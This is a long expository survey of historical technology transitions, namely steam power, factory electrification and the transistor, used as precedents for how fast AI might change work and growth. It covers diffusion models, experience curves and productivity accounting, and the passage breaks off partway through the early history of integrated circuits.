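# The Shift to Integrated Circuits and Other Technology Transitions as Precedents for the Speed of AI-Driven Change

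## How the speed of a technology transition is measured

A technology transition is the replacement of one way of doing a job by another across an industry or a whole economy. Steam engines displaced water wheels, electric motors displaced steam engines, and integrated circuits (complete circuits in one piece of semiconductor) displaced transistors that workers wired together one at a time. Historians and economists have dated many of these changes closely enough to say how long each took. People now use these figures as precedents when they argue about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will change work and economic growth. The precedents support different conclusions, partly because people measure transitions from different starting points and to different end points.

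Economists call the broadest of these inventions general-purpose technologies. The term usually means a technology that many industries use, that keeps improving for decades, and that prompts further inventions in those industries. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined it this way in 1995, and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a study that compares AI with electricity and computing, still uses their definition.

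That last feature separates a lasting effect on growth from a temporary one. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electric current. Better light raised output per hour while workplaces were installing bulbs. Once every workplace had them, output per hour stayed at its new level, but the extra growth stopped. Dynamos also let firms drop the belts that had tied their machines to a central engine and lay out their factories differently, which brought further gains.

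The definition does not specify how many industries count as "many", so economists can argue for a long time over whether a new technology qualifies. It also does not specify how fast the technology must spread, although one that depends on decades of improvement and on other people's inventions is unlikely to have its full effect at once.

### Four intervals

The time between an invention and its economic effect can be divided into four intervals. The first runs from invention to first sale, the second until the technology makes up half of new purchases, the third until it makes up half of the equipment in use, and the fourth until it visibly affects national productivity. These intervals can differ in length by decades, and the length of one is a poor predictor of the others.

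Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, uses nuclear power to illustrate the gap between invention and first sale. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago demonstrated a controlled chain reaction in 1942, and the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began to generate commercial electricity in 1958. Grubler cites Gerhard Mensch's count of several hundred major innovations from the past two centuries, for which the gap was typically fifteen to forty years. Diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users, begins only after the first sale, and most inventions never get that far. The adoption lag is the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a particular country, industry or firm.

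A new technology can take over new purchases much faster than it replaces the equipment in use, because people keep what they own until it wears out. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) gives the example of the catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust. Regulation brought it into every new American car within a year, but it took ten years to reach 80% of the cars on the road and twenty to reach 98%.

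Brazil's flexfuel cars, which run on petrol, ethanol or a mixture, also show a gap between adoption and use. They made up 90% of new car purchases in 2009 but only 40% of registered cars in 2010, and the domestic ethanol they burned supplied 18% of the energy in road transport. A driver could own a flexfuel car and fill it with petrol. Intensity of use is how much adopters use a technology, as distinct from whether they use it at all.

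National productivity gains take even longer to appear. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) puts steam's main contribution to British productivity growth about 80 years after James Watt's engine, and electricity's main contribution in the United States about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Both periods start near the beginning of commercial use, so they include the whole period of diffusion as well as any delay after it.

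### The logistic curve and the takeover time

The market share of a successful new technology usually traces an S over time: slow growth, then fast, then slow again towards a ceiling. The logistic curve is the simplest formula with that shape. Write s(t) for the new technology's share at time t, t₀ for the moment when it has half the market, and b for the steepness of the climb:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(t − t₀)))

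Dividing the new technology's share by the old one's gives

s / (1 − s) = exp(b(t − t₀))

and taking natural logarithms gives

ln(s / (1 − s)) = b(t − t₀)

The result is a straight line with slope b when plotted against time, so the ratio of new to old multiplies by the same factor every year of the transition.

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed this model for cases where a new product replaces an old one that meets the same need. They summarised each case by its takeover time, the years a technology needs to go from 10% to 90% of its market. At 10% the ratio of new to old is 1/9, and its logarithm is −2.197. At 90% the ratio is 9 and the logarithm is +2.197. The line has to climb 4.394 (which is ln 81) at a rate of b a year, so

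takeover time = 4.39 / b

The climb from 1% to 50% of the market takes 4.60 / b, slightly longer than the takeover time. A technology that looks negligible at 1% may therefore reach half the market in that time, provided it stays on the curve.

In a hypothetical market, factories buy the same number of pumps every year and scrap each pump after 15 years. A new kind of pump enters the market with b = 0.44, so the ratio of new-pump to old-pump purchases rises by 55% a year and the takeover time is 4.39 / 0.44, or about ten years. If year 0 is the year in which the new pump has 1.2% of purchases, t₀ is year 10.

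| Year | New pump's share of purchases | New pump's share of pumps in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% |
| 15 | 90% | 35% |
| 20 | 99% | 65% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 90% |

Half the pumps in use are the new kind by the middle of year 17, half a pump's lifetime after the new kind reaches half of purchases. Measured by sales, the transition is nearly over in year 15, but two-thirds of the pumps in use are still the old kind.

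Lifetimes have the same effect in real data. Grubler puts the takeover time at twelve years both for cars replacing horses in the United States and for catalytic converters spreading through the car fleet. He suggests that the times match because horses and cars both had working lives of about ten to twelve years.

Fisher and Pry fitted their line to 17 substitutions. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reprints the results, including 10.5 years for the basic oxygen furnace to replace the open-hearth furnace in steelmaking and 58 years for synthetic rubber to replace natural rubber. Rubber deviates most from its fitted line because of the wartime push for synthetics in the 1940s. The other fits are close, and Peterka stresses that they are fits to shares. Outside events raise and lower a commodity's total output, but the shares of the new and old technologies tend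 to stay on trend.

A good fit to past data is weaker evidence than it looks. The Fisher-Pry formula assumes that the new technology will take the whole market. Grubler's version adds a third number for the ceiling, but early data rarely show whether that ceiling is 100% or 30%. One of the 17 cases Fisher and Pry published in 1971 was plastic replacing metal in cars, which they projected would reach the halfway point in 1981. Cars are still mostly metal by weight. Researchers also tend to study technologies that succeeded, as Grubler and colleagues acknowledge, so the collections contain few technologies that stopped at 3% of the market.

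### Falling costs

Price is one of the things that move buyers up the curve, and the cost of a new product tends to fall as manufacturers gain practice. The experience curve relates the cost of one unit, c, to the number of units that the industry has ever made, X:

c = a × X^(−α)

Here a is the cost of the first unit and α sets how steeply cost falls. The engineer T. P. Wright noticed the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a study of how to invest in improving technologies, gives the usual measure, the learning rate. This is the fraction by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles, and it equals 1 − 2^(−α).

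With α = 0.322, the learning rate is 20%, so a component that costs $10 when the industry has made one million costs $8 at two million and $6.40 at four million. The cost halves when cumulative output reaches about 8.6 times its original level. Cumulative output of a new product can grow that much in a few years, but for an old product with billions of units already made, it may never do so again.

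It is harder to establish whether output causes the fall in cost. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, cost falls at a steady rate of αg a year, just as it would if it depended only on time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that actual cumulative output follows a fairly smooth exponential trend, so forecasts based on experience and forecasts based on time are much alike. The distinction matters to a government that buys early at high prices, because its orders speed up the fall in cost only if output causes it.

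### Share times growth

Growth accounting is the method by which economists divide a country's growth among its sources. For a single technology it comes down to a simple rule:

contribution to growth ≈ share of the economy × the technology's own growth rate

A technology that makes up 2% of the economy and grows by 20% a year adds 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. One that makes up 0.1% and grows just as fast adds 0.02 points, far too little to notice in national statistics. If prices stay steady and the economy grows by 2% a year, the smaller technology needs about 18 years of 20% growth to reach 2% of the economy. A technology can therefore grow quickly for nearly two decades and barely show in the national figures, even if neither the technology nor its users have failed.

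Falling prices lengthen the delay before a technology noticeably raises output growth, because its contribution depends on its share of income, which is measured in money. In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, Oliner and Sichel (1994) calculated this contribution for computers in American business. The quality-adjusted stock of computing equipment grew by 27.6% a year between 1970 and 1992, multiplying more than 400 times. Yet computers became so much cheaper that in 1993 they still made up only 2% of the value of business equipment and buildings. Their share of income averaged 0.6%, and they contributed 0.16 percentage points a year to output growth of 2.77%.

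This accounting rule can overstate or understate a technology's effect on growth. Oliner and Sichel point out that firms without computers would have spent more on other equipment, so growth would not necessarily have been lower by the full 0.16 points. The rule can also miss gains that come from reorganising work, as when firms redesigned factories after electricity replaced steam. Those gains appear in total factor productivity, the output growth left over after statisticians have counted the growth in labour and capital. They also depend on complementary investment in the new buildings, skills, software and ways of working that a technology needs before it delivers its full benefit. Because the spending comes first, measured productivity may dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

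### Fast and slow at once

In 2016, energy researchers argued over how to measure the speed of a transition. Benjamin Sovacool had collected examples of energy transitions that took years rather than generations, and Grubler and colleagues replied that he had compared unlike things. *The history and politics of energy transitions*, a working paper on the debate, describes both views as partly right.

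Some of the disagreement was over what market share marks the end of a transition. Sovacool used 25%, where earlier historical studies had used 50%, and Grubler and colleagues object that this halved his transition times. On a logistic curve, the lower endpoint does halve the time if measurement starts at 10%, but it shortens the time by only about a quarter if measurement starts at 1%, the threshold they attribute to him.

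Their stronger objection is that many transitions look quick because the analyst starts measuring after years of trials elsewhere. Nuno Bento and Charlie Wilson measured the formative phase of 16 energy technologies, which runs from the start of regular commercial production until 2.5% of potential users have adopted the technology, and found that it averaged 22 years. A country that imports the finished product can skip most of this phase.

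The speed of a transition also depends on how much has to change. American railways could use existing track when they replaced their steam locomotives, and the takeover time was 12 years. The railway network had taken 54 years to grow, and the country's transport infrastructure as a whole took 80. In the Soviet Union, under central planning, locomotives took 13 years and transport infrastructure also took 80.

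The choice of starting date can change the result just as much. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* measures the time from a breakthrough to a first usable product. For electricity, it counts from Edison's lamp and first power station (1879–82) to the Niagara transmission line of 1896, and for computing, from the microprocessor of 1971 to the home computers of 1977. For AI, it counts from AlexNet, an image-recognition system of 2012, to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. By these dates, the wait fell from fourteen years for electricity to six for computing and for AI. But by Oliner and Sichel's figures, computers already made up 0.8% of the value of American business equipment and buildings in 1970, a year before the paper's starting date for computing. If the count starts with the first commercial computers of the early 1950s, the wait for home computers was about 25 years.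 Researchers were also building neural networks in the 1950s, and counting from then gives AI a wait of about sixty years.

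## Steam and electric power in factories, 1770s to 1930

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and steam took about another hundred years to become Britain's ordinary source of power. In the figures Crafts uses, British steam engines supplied 5,000 horsepower in 1760, while water wheels supplied 70,000. Steam reached 35,000 horsepower in 1800, matched water at 160,000 in 1830, and passed two million by 1870. On these figures, steam's share of the power in use rose from 10% in the mid-1770s to 90% soon after 1870, a takeover time of about 95 years.

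Early steam engines burned so much coal that water power remained the better choice for many uses. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 lb of coal per horsepower-hour, and Watt's burned 12.5 lb. High-pressure engines later needed far less. Arthur Woolf pioneered them early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where coal was expensive for the tin mines, but they were not economical in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Coal use fell to about 5 lb per horsepower-hour by mid-century and 2 lb by the early twentieth century. In a textile mill near cheap coal, a steam horsepower cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

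Steam power long remained concentrated in a few British industries. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of it, while farming and most services used hardly any. American manufacturers switched from water to steam even later than British ones. Steam became cheaper than water power in most places only in the 1850s, and American manufacturers began using more steam than water power in the 1860s.

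### How much steam added to growth

Crafts estimates steam's effect on output per worker by adding two amounts. One is the growth of steam power per worker multiplied by steam engines' share of national income. Steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year in both 1800–30 and 1870–1910, but the engines' share of income was 0.4% in the earlier period and 2.2% in the later one. The growth in steam power therefore added 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker in the earlier period and 0.09 points in the later one.

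The other amount is the saving from cheaper steam power. At 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Multiplying the £3.90 difference by the 9.66 million horsepower in use at the end of the period gives £37.7 million, or 1.8% of national output, which is about 0.05 percentage points a year over forty years. Crafts makes a similar calculation for railways, which began as a use of the steam engine.

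| Period | Factory and mine engines | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Railways supplied most of steam's peak contribution, in 1850–70. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30% of a year's national output. Engines in factories and mines made their largest contribution only after 1870, more than a century after Watt's patent. The lag of about 80 years runs to the start of the 1850–70 peak, and the lag of about a hundred years in the version Crafts published in 2004 runs to its end.

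Even at its peak, steam added less than 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in British output per worker. That was roughly a third of total growth in the middle of the nineteenth century, which was only a little over 1% a year. Before 1830, steam contributed almost nothing. These estimates leave out gains that steam made possible in other industries. Crafts argues that these gains were negligible before 1850, since inventors had first developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. They were probably larger afterwards, when better engines gave factories a steadier drive and steamships cut the cost of trade. Counting them would therefore raise the later estimates most, and would still show a long delay before steam had much effect on productivity.

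### A factory on shafts and belts

Steam spread slowly mainly because engines took a long time to become cheap to run. Factories hardly had to change to use them, since a steam engine could turn the same shafts as a water wheel. Electric motors eventually changed the whole factory building, as Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires*, a history of American factories between 1880 and 1930.

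In a typical factory before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and other belts carried it down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required. An operator started a machine by engaging a clutch or by pulling a lever that moved the belt from an idle pulley to a driving pulley.

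All the shafting turned from morning to night, however few machines were working. Turning it took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's output. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the whole factory. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting and belts and thousands of drip oilers. Machine operators had to keep the oilers filled and shorten the belts as they stretched. Fire could spread through the holes where belts passed between floors, so owners often enclosed the belts in costly towers.

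### From one large motor to a motor on every machine

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Most early buyers replaced the engine with an electric motor, an arrangement Devine calls electric line shaft drive. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, through the shafts that the old engines had turned. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the weaving floor. Some old plants worked this way until the 1960s.

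Group drive gave each set of machines its own motor and short line shaft. An early example was General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting, roughly 120 feet each. A manager could stop one group of machines while the others ran, and a broken shaft stopped only one shop. Shops could also face in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that a single system of belts could hardly have driven.

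Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1% of that cost. Wengenroth (1993) observes in *How They Won the Market* that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established, and that its backers had to find something steam could not easily do. They first hoped that small motors would revive craft workshops.

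The larger advantage came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and the shafting disappeared. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so workers no longer carried half-finished goods back and forth across the floor. Roofs and walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Removing the belts made room for overhead cranes and skylights and reduced the greasy dust in the air. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

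Unit drive also made machines easier to maintain and control. Workers no longer had to oil shafts or tighten belts, and a failed motor stopped only one machine. Belts had slipped under heavy loads, which slowed the work and spoiled some of it, whereas a separate motor held a steadier speed. A firm could add a department without rehanging shafts or halting production in neighboring ones.

Equipping a plant with unit drive usually cost more than with group drive because it required more motor capacity. A motor for a group of machines only had to meet their average load plus a margin, since they seldom all needed full power at once. With unit drive, each motor had to meet its own machine's maximum load, and the motors together often had five to seven times the capacity of one group motor. Owners accepted the higher cost to increase output. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric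 driving often raised production by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. His evidence came from manufacturers who had chosen electricity and were describing their success to engineering societies, so it probably overstates what an average factory gained.

The machines also had to change. Toolmakers had designed lathes and drills to be driven by belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers offered only 30% of their models in a form suited to unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as only a trend. In 1926, a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses, although he thought unit drive had become the more common choice for new equipment.

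### The rise of the 1920s

Devine gives the share of factory machinery's power capacity that came from electric motors, alongside indexes of manufacturing productivity by the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
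| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour in manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital fell for forty years before it began to rise. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. A few fast-growing industries cannot account for such a broad rise, so David and Wright looked for causes that affected nearly every factory.

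Electric power went on sale in 1882, but by 1899 electric light reached only 3% of American homes and motors supplied under 5% of the power driving factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David argued that large gains in national productivity could not come much sooner than that. He used this delay to explain why computers, in Robert Solow's remark, were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

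His explanation starts with factories that were old but still worth running. Suppose an existing plant can make a unit for $90 in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric plant could make it for $75, plus $20 per unit for construction. Anyone building a factory would choose the electric design, because a new plant of the old type would cost $90 plus the same $20. But the owner of the old plant has already paid for it and would lose $5 per unit by replacing it, so the owner waits until repairs raise the old plant's costs or new plants become cheaper. Meanwhile, many owners added motors to their existing plants, which brought only part of the benefit.

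Power was also expensive until late in the period. David and Wright find that its real price fell substantially only after 1914–17. In 1909, manufacturers generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919, they bought electricity from utilities for 57% of that capacity. Steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper to run, and utilities had joined their networks across whole regions after state regulation freed them from control by individual towns. Factories still adopted electricity well before farms, only a tenth of which had it by 1930.

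Expertise was also scarce. David points out that each industry and site needed its own detailed plan for an electric factory, and that the country had to build up a body of architects and engineers experienced in this work. Utilities supplied some of this skill. In 1905, Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms building new plants had access to cheap power and experienced designers.

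The figures for electric power support only part of this account. Motors' share of factory drive rose by about 20 percentage points in the first decade of the table, 28 in the second and 25 in the third. If productivity had followed the spread of motors, it should have risen about as fast before 1919 as after. David's argument therefore depends on how factories used their motors, and especially on the move from group drive to unit drive. Nobody collected national figures on that move. Devine uses engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities to date it to the years after the First World War. His one indirect measure is factory power capacity per unit of capital, which hardly changed between 1889 and 1909, fell slightly by 1919, and then rose by 36% in the 1920s, as one would expect if firms were replacing each large motor with many small ones.

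### Other causes of the rise

David and Wright credit changes in the labor market and new assembly methods, as well as electricity, for the rise in output per hour. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the United States in the decade before 1914. The war stopped this immigration and new laws kept it from resuming, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers who paid more chose their workers more carefully and kept them longer, which would have raised output per hour even without new motors. Henry Ford's assembly methods also spread during the 1920s, partly because the company explained them openly to other manufacturers.

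However, output per unit of capital rose by about half. If expensive labour had been the main cause, it should have kept falling as firms bought more machinery for each worker. David and Wright also found that it rose most in the industries where electric power spread most. Some of the rise occurred because, when a factory began to buy its electricity, the boilers and generators counted as the utility's capital instead of the factory's. A correlation across industries also cannot separate the effect of motors from that of the assembly lines that depended on them. Growth-accounting studies, including David's, attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's rise in manufacturing total factor productivity to electrification.

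The date of the acceleration is also open to dispute. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, used a statistical filter to separate the trend in output per worker from booms and slumps. They found that the American trend began to steepen around 1906 and levelled off at a higher rate after about 1924. Growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1889 to 1906 and 2.2% from 1906 to 1929. Part of the 1920s surge was therefore a cyclical boom on top of a change that had started earlier. By this dating, the acceleration began about 24 years after Edison first sold power, rather than 37. At that point, electric motors supplied well under a quarter of the power that drove factory machinery.

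Ristuccia and Solomou also compared the United States with Britain, Germany and Japan, which were ten to fifteen years behind in electrifying their factories. If electricity caused the American acceleration, growth in the other countries should have accelerated later. In Britain, growth in manufacturing output per worker rose from 1.3% a year before 1913 to 2.5% between 1929 and 1937. In Japan, it rose from 0.9% a year between 1896 and 1927 to 3.1% between 1927 and 1938. Germany electrified at about the same time as Britain, but its growth after 1925 was no faster than in its good years before the war. War losses, hyperinflation and state controls may explain the German result, but one exception among only four countries considerably weakens the evidence. Their later paper, *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, also covered France and found no general productivity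 bonus from electric power.

### Evidence from counties and mills

National figures average over places that had cheap power and places that had none. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) separates them using census data on 142 industries in 134 mostly urban areas between 1890 and 1940. Cheap electricity should have helped power-intensive industries more than others, and mainly near hydroelectric plants, because early lines could not carry power far at a reasonable cost. The paper therefore measures the productivity gap between power-intensive industries and others, and compares its growth in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant with its growth elsewhere. This comparison removes any influence that affected a whole industry nationwide or all the industries in one county.

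By 1900, the productivity gap between industries that used more power and those that used less was already widening faster near hydroelectric plants than elsewhere. By 1920, productivity near the plants had grown about 10% faster in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use than in one at the 25th, relative to the same comparison elsewhere. Industries in these counties that used a lot of power also bought more machinery and changed their mix of workers within ten years. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared industries alone, they found the familiar long delay. They conclude that electricity had quick effects wherever it was cheap, but that few places had cheap electricity at first. This supports David's point about the price of power. It also suggests that old buildings and missing skills held firms back less than he supposed.

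The effect seems too large to come from greater electricity use alone, though. In 1920, the corresponding difference in the growth of electricity use was also about 10%. Power was a small part of costs, so a tenth more electricity would not by itself raise output per worker by a tenth. Either firms gained far more from reorganising than from cheap energy, or something else about places near hydroelectric plants favoured industries that used a lot of power. The study's controls make the second explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

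Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used reports on 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. He compared the change in each mill's productivity after it electrified with the change over the same years in mills that did not. Electrification raised output per worker by 10% and total factor productivity by 9%. The state did not ask mills for the value of their output until 1912, so these estimates don't show how much the earliest adopters gained.

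Damron found that electrified mills had more spindles and more horsepower per worker, but that this explained little of the gain. They were no more likely to run a night shift, and they did not move to more valuable products. By elimination, he credits better layout and a smoother flow of work. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also more productive than those that kept some steam or water power, as David's account predicts, but this comparison is between different mills, so the difference may partly reflect better management.

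In the same records, mills with water power were slower to electrify than mills with steam engines, which fits the argument that owners waited while their existing plant was still worth running. Hornbeck and colleagues, in a 2024 study that Damron cites, found that investment in water power had slowed the adoption of steam in the same way. In other North Carolina industries, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity. So were factories owned by corporations, mainly because they had more capital. For a small firm, a shortage of money may have mattered as much as any of David's three obstacles.

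A 9% gain per mill is small compared with the national rise in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. By Kendrick's estimates, total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by 76% in that decade. Motors' share of factory drive grew by 25 percentage points, so a 9% gain in the factories that switched would have raised productivity across manufacturing by only a little over 2%. For electricity to explain a quarter of the national rise, let alone half, the gains must have been much larger in other industries, in new factories designed around electric power, or in electrified plants that later changed from group drive to unit drive. Damron's before-and-after comparison cannot include mills that were electric from the start, and the state's reports did not record which kind of drive a mill used.

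## From the transistor to the integrated circuit, 1947 to 1965

A transistor is a small piece of solid material that can amplify an electrical signal or switch a current on and off, as vacuum tubes did in radios, radar and early computers. Transistors replaced tubes in hearing aids within two years of reaching the market, but a decade later television makers had hardly begun to use them. Electric motors, by comparison, took nearly forty years to supply half the power that drove American factories.

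John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley invented the transistor in 1947 at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. The company expected its mechanical relays to fall behind the growing number of calls and wanted an electronic replacement, but vacuum tubes were too bulky, expensive and fragile. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the American government's part in the microelectronics industry, cites a 1952 study which found that tube trouble kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working properly.

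### AT&T licenses the transistor

AT&T held the transistor patents but offered licences widely and invited other companies in to learn. About 300 people, 121 of them from the armed services, came to Bell Labs in September 1951 to hear what the transistor could do. In April 1952 Bell Labs held a nine-day course on how to make one. According to the Computer History Museum's *1952* entry on licensing, 40 companies attended, each having paid a $25,000 fee. The course produced two thick volumes of instructions, known inside Bell Labs as "the Bible". Much of the advice soon went out of date, as Mowery (2011) notes in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, because it dealt with the early point-contact transistor, which the junction transistor was about to replace.

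The company had several reasons to share. It expected to gain more from other firms' improvements than it would lose in revenue, and one of its vice-presidents later explained that "we couldn't make all the technical contributions". The Justice Department had also filed an antitrust suit against AT&T in 1949, and high licence fees would have drawn attention to its market power. The settlement of 1956 confined AT&T to telecommunications and led it to license its semiconductor patents to anyone at a nominal rate, usually in exchange for the use of the other firm's patents. Bell Labs had also feared that the armed services would classify the transistor, so it told them about it only a week before the public announcement in 1948.

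The transistor was unusually easy for competitors to adopt. By 1959, firms other than AT&T's manufacturing arm and the established tube makers sold 63% of American semiconductors.

### Hearing aids first, televisions last

The first hearing aid with a transistor went on sale in late 1952. PBS's *Hearing Aid* describes it as a $229.50 hybrid with two tubes and one transistor. Within months a rival was selling a model with a single transistor for $74.50. AT&T helped by giving hearing-aid makers free licences, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work with deaf people. By 1954, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952* entry on consumer products, 97% of hearing aids used only transistors. The first transistor radio sold in American shops, the Regency TR-1, followed in October 1954 at $49.95 and sold more than 100,000 units. AT&T was slower to use transistors in its own equipment, starting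 in 1954 with a device that routed long-distance calls, according to IEEE-USA InSight.

These were products in which a lighter device and a smaller battery justified a more expensive part. Elsewhere the tube lasted much longer, including in radios that plugged into the wall. By 1963, sixteen years after its invention, the transistor had taken over one small market but had barely entered television, one of the largest. In a breakdown of that year's American transistor sales, which Langlois and Steinmueller reprint in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, military and space buyers account for 47% of a total of about $252 million. Industry bought 37%, with computers the largest item at $41.6 million, and consumer products took 16%. Makers of car radios and portable radios together bought $33 million worth, while television makers bought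 $0.3 million.

### Silicon overtakes germanium

Most early transistors were made of germanium, which was easier to purify and work than silicon. But germanium transistors failed in the heat that military equipment had to withstand, so the armed services wanted silicon. Texas Instruments, then a small newcomer to the business, was the first to sell a silicon transistor, and for about three years no other company could make one. Slomovic dates the first sale to 1954 in one chapter and 1952 in another. Mowery supports 1954, as do Langlois and Steinmueller.

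Langlois and Steinmueller give American sales and average prices for both kinds. The last column, silicon's share of units, follows from their figures.

| Year | Germanium, millions sold | Germanium, average price | Silicon, millions sold | Silicon, average price | Silicon share of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27.7 | $1.85 | 1.0 | $17.81 | 3% |
| 1958 | 45.0 | $1.79 | 2.1 | $15.57 | 4% |
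| 1959 | 77.5 | $1.96 | 4.8 | $14.53 | 6% |
| 1960 | 119.1 | $1.70 | 8.8 | $11.27 | 7% |
| 1961 | 177.9 | $1.14 | 13.0 | $7.48 | 7% |
| 1962 | 213.7 | $0.82 | 26.6 | $4.39 | 11% |
| 1963 | 249.4 | $0.69 | 50.6 | $2.65 | 17% |
| 1964 | 288.8 | $0.57 | 118.1 | $1.46 | 29% |
| 1965 | 333.6 | $0.50 | 274.5 | $0.86 | 45% |

The price of a silicon transistor fell by 18% from 1957 to 1959 and by 94% from 1959 to 1965. Langlois and Steinmueller attribute the rapid fall after 1959 to the planar process, a manufacturing method that Fairchild Semiconductor introduced in those years. The process did not suit germanium. Growing output would also have lowered the price. With each doubling of cumulative sales, counted from the start of 1957, the price fell by about 29% for silicon transistors and about 20% for germanium ones. Both figures would be somewhat higher if the count included transistors sold before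 1957. They are close to the economist John Tilton's 1971 estimate that the cost of early semiconductors fell by 20 to 30% with each doubling.

The series also shows how a forecast from early data can go wrong. The ratio of silicon to germanium sales rose by 19% a year from 1957 to 1961. Extending that trend would have put silicon at half of all sales in about 1976. But the ratio rose by 83% a year over the next four years, and according to Slomovic, silicon devices passed germanium ones in 1966. A logistic forecast assumes constant steepness, but a new production method made this curve steeper partway up.

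### Thousands of parts, joined by hand

Cheap, reliable transistors encouraged engineers to design equipment with many more of them. Each transistor was a discrete component, made and packaged singly, and workers had to connect it to other transistors, resistors and capacitors one joint at a time. *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a 1965 account by Air Force Systems Command, reports that the number of tubes and other active parts in a bomber rose twelvefold between the B-17 of the Second World War and the B-58 of the late 1950s. Some complex equipment ran for only minutes between failures.

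More reliable parts could not solve this problem for long. Suppose a machine has 10,000 joints, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight. The chance that every joint holds is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. Making the joints ten times more reliable raises that chance to about 90%, but a machine with ten times as many of the improved joints is back at 37%. Jack Morton of Bell Labs called the problem the "tyranny of numbers".

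The armed services paid for several attempts to avoid it. The Navy and the National Bureau of Standards spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy between 1950 and 1953. Their machines made circuits as small stacks of parts, with wires running up the sides and a vacuum tube on top. The production line worked, but new methods of making transistors had left it obsolete by the time it was finished.

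The Army's Micro-Module programme followed the same plan with transistors in place of tubes. The Signal Corps spent $26 million on it between 1957 and 1963, mostly at the electronics company RCA. The modules were smaller and more reliable than ordinary transistor circuits, and machines could assemble them, but they still contained separate parts that had to be joined together.

Other Army and Navy laboratories deposited thin films of material on an inert base to form the resistors, capacitors and connections, which removed many of the joints. They could not make good transistors this way, so they added those separately.

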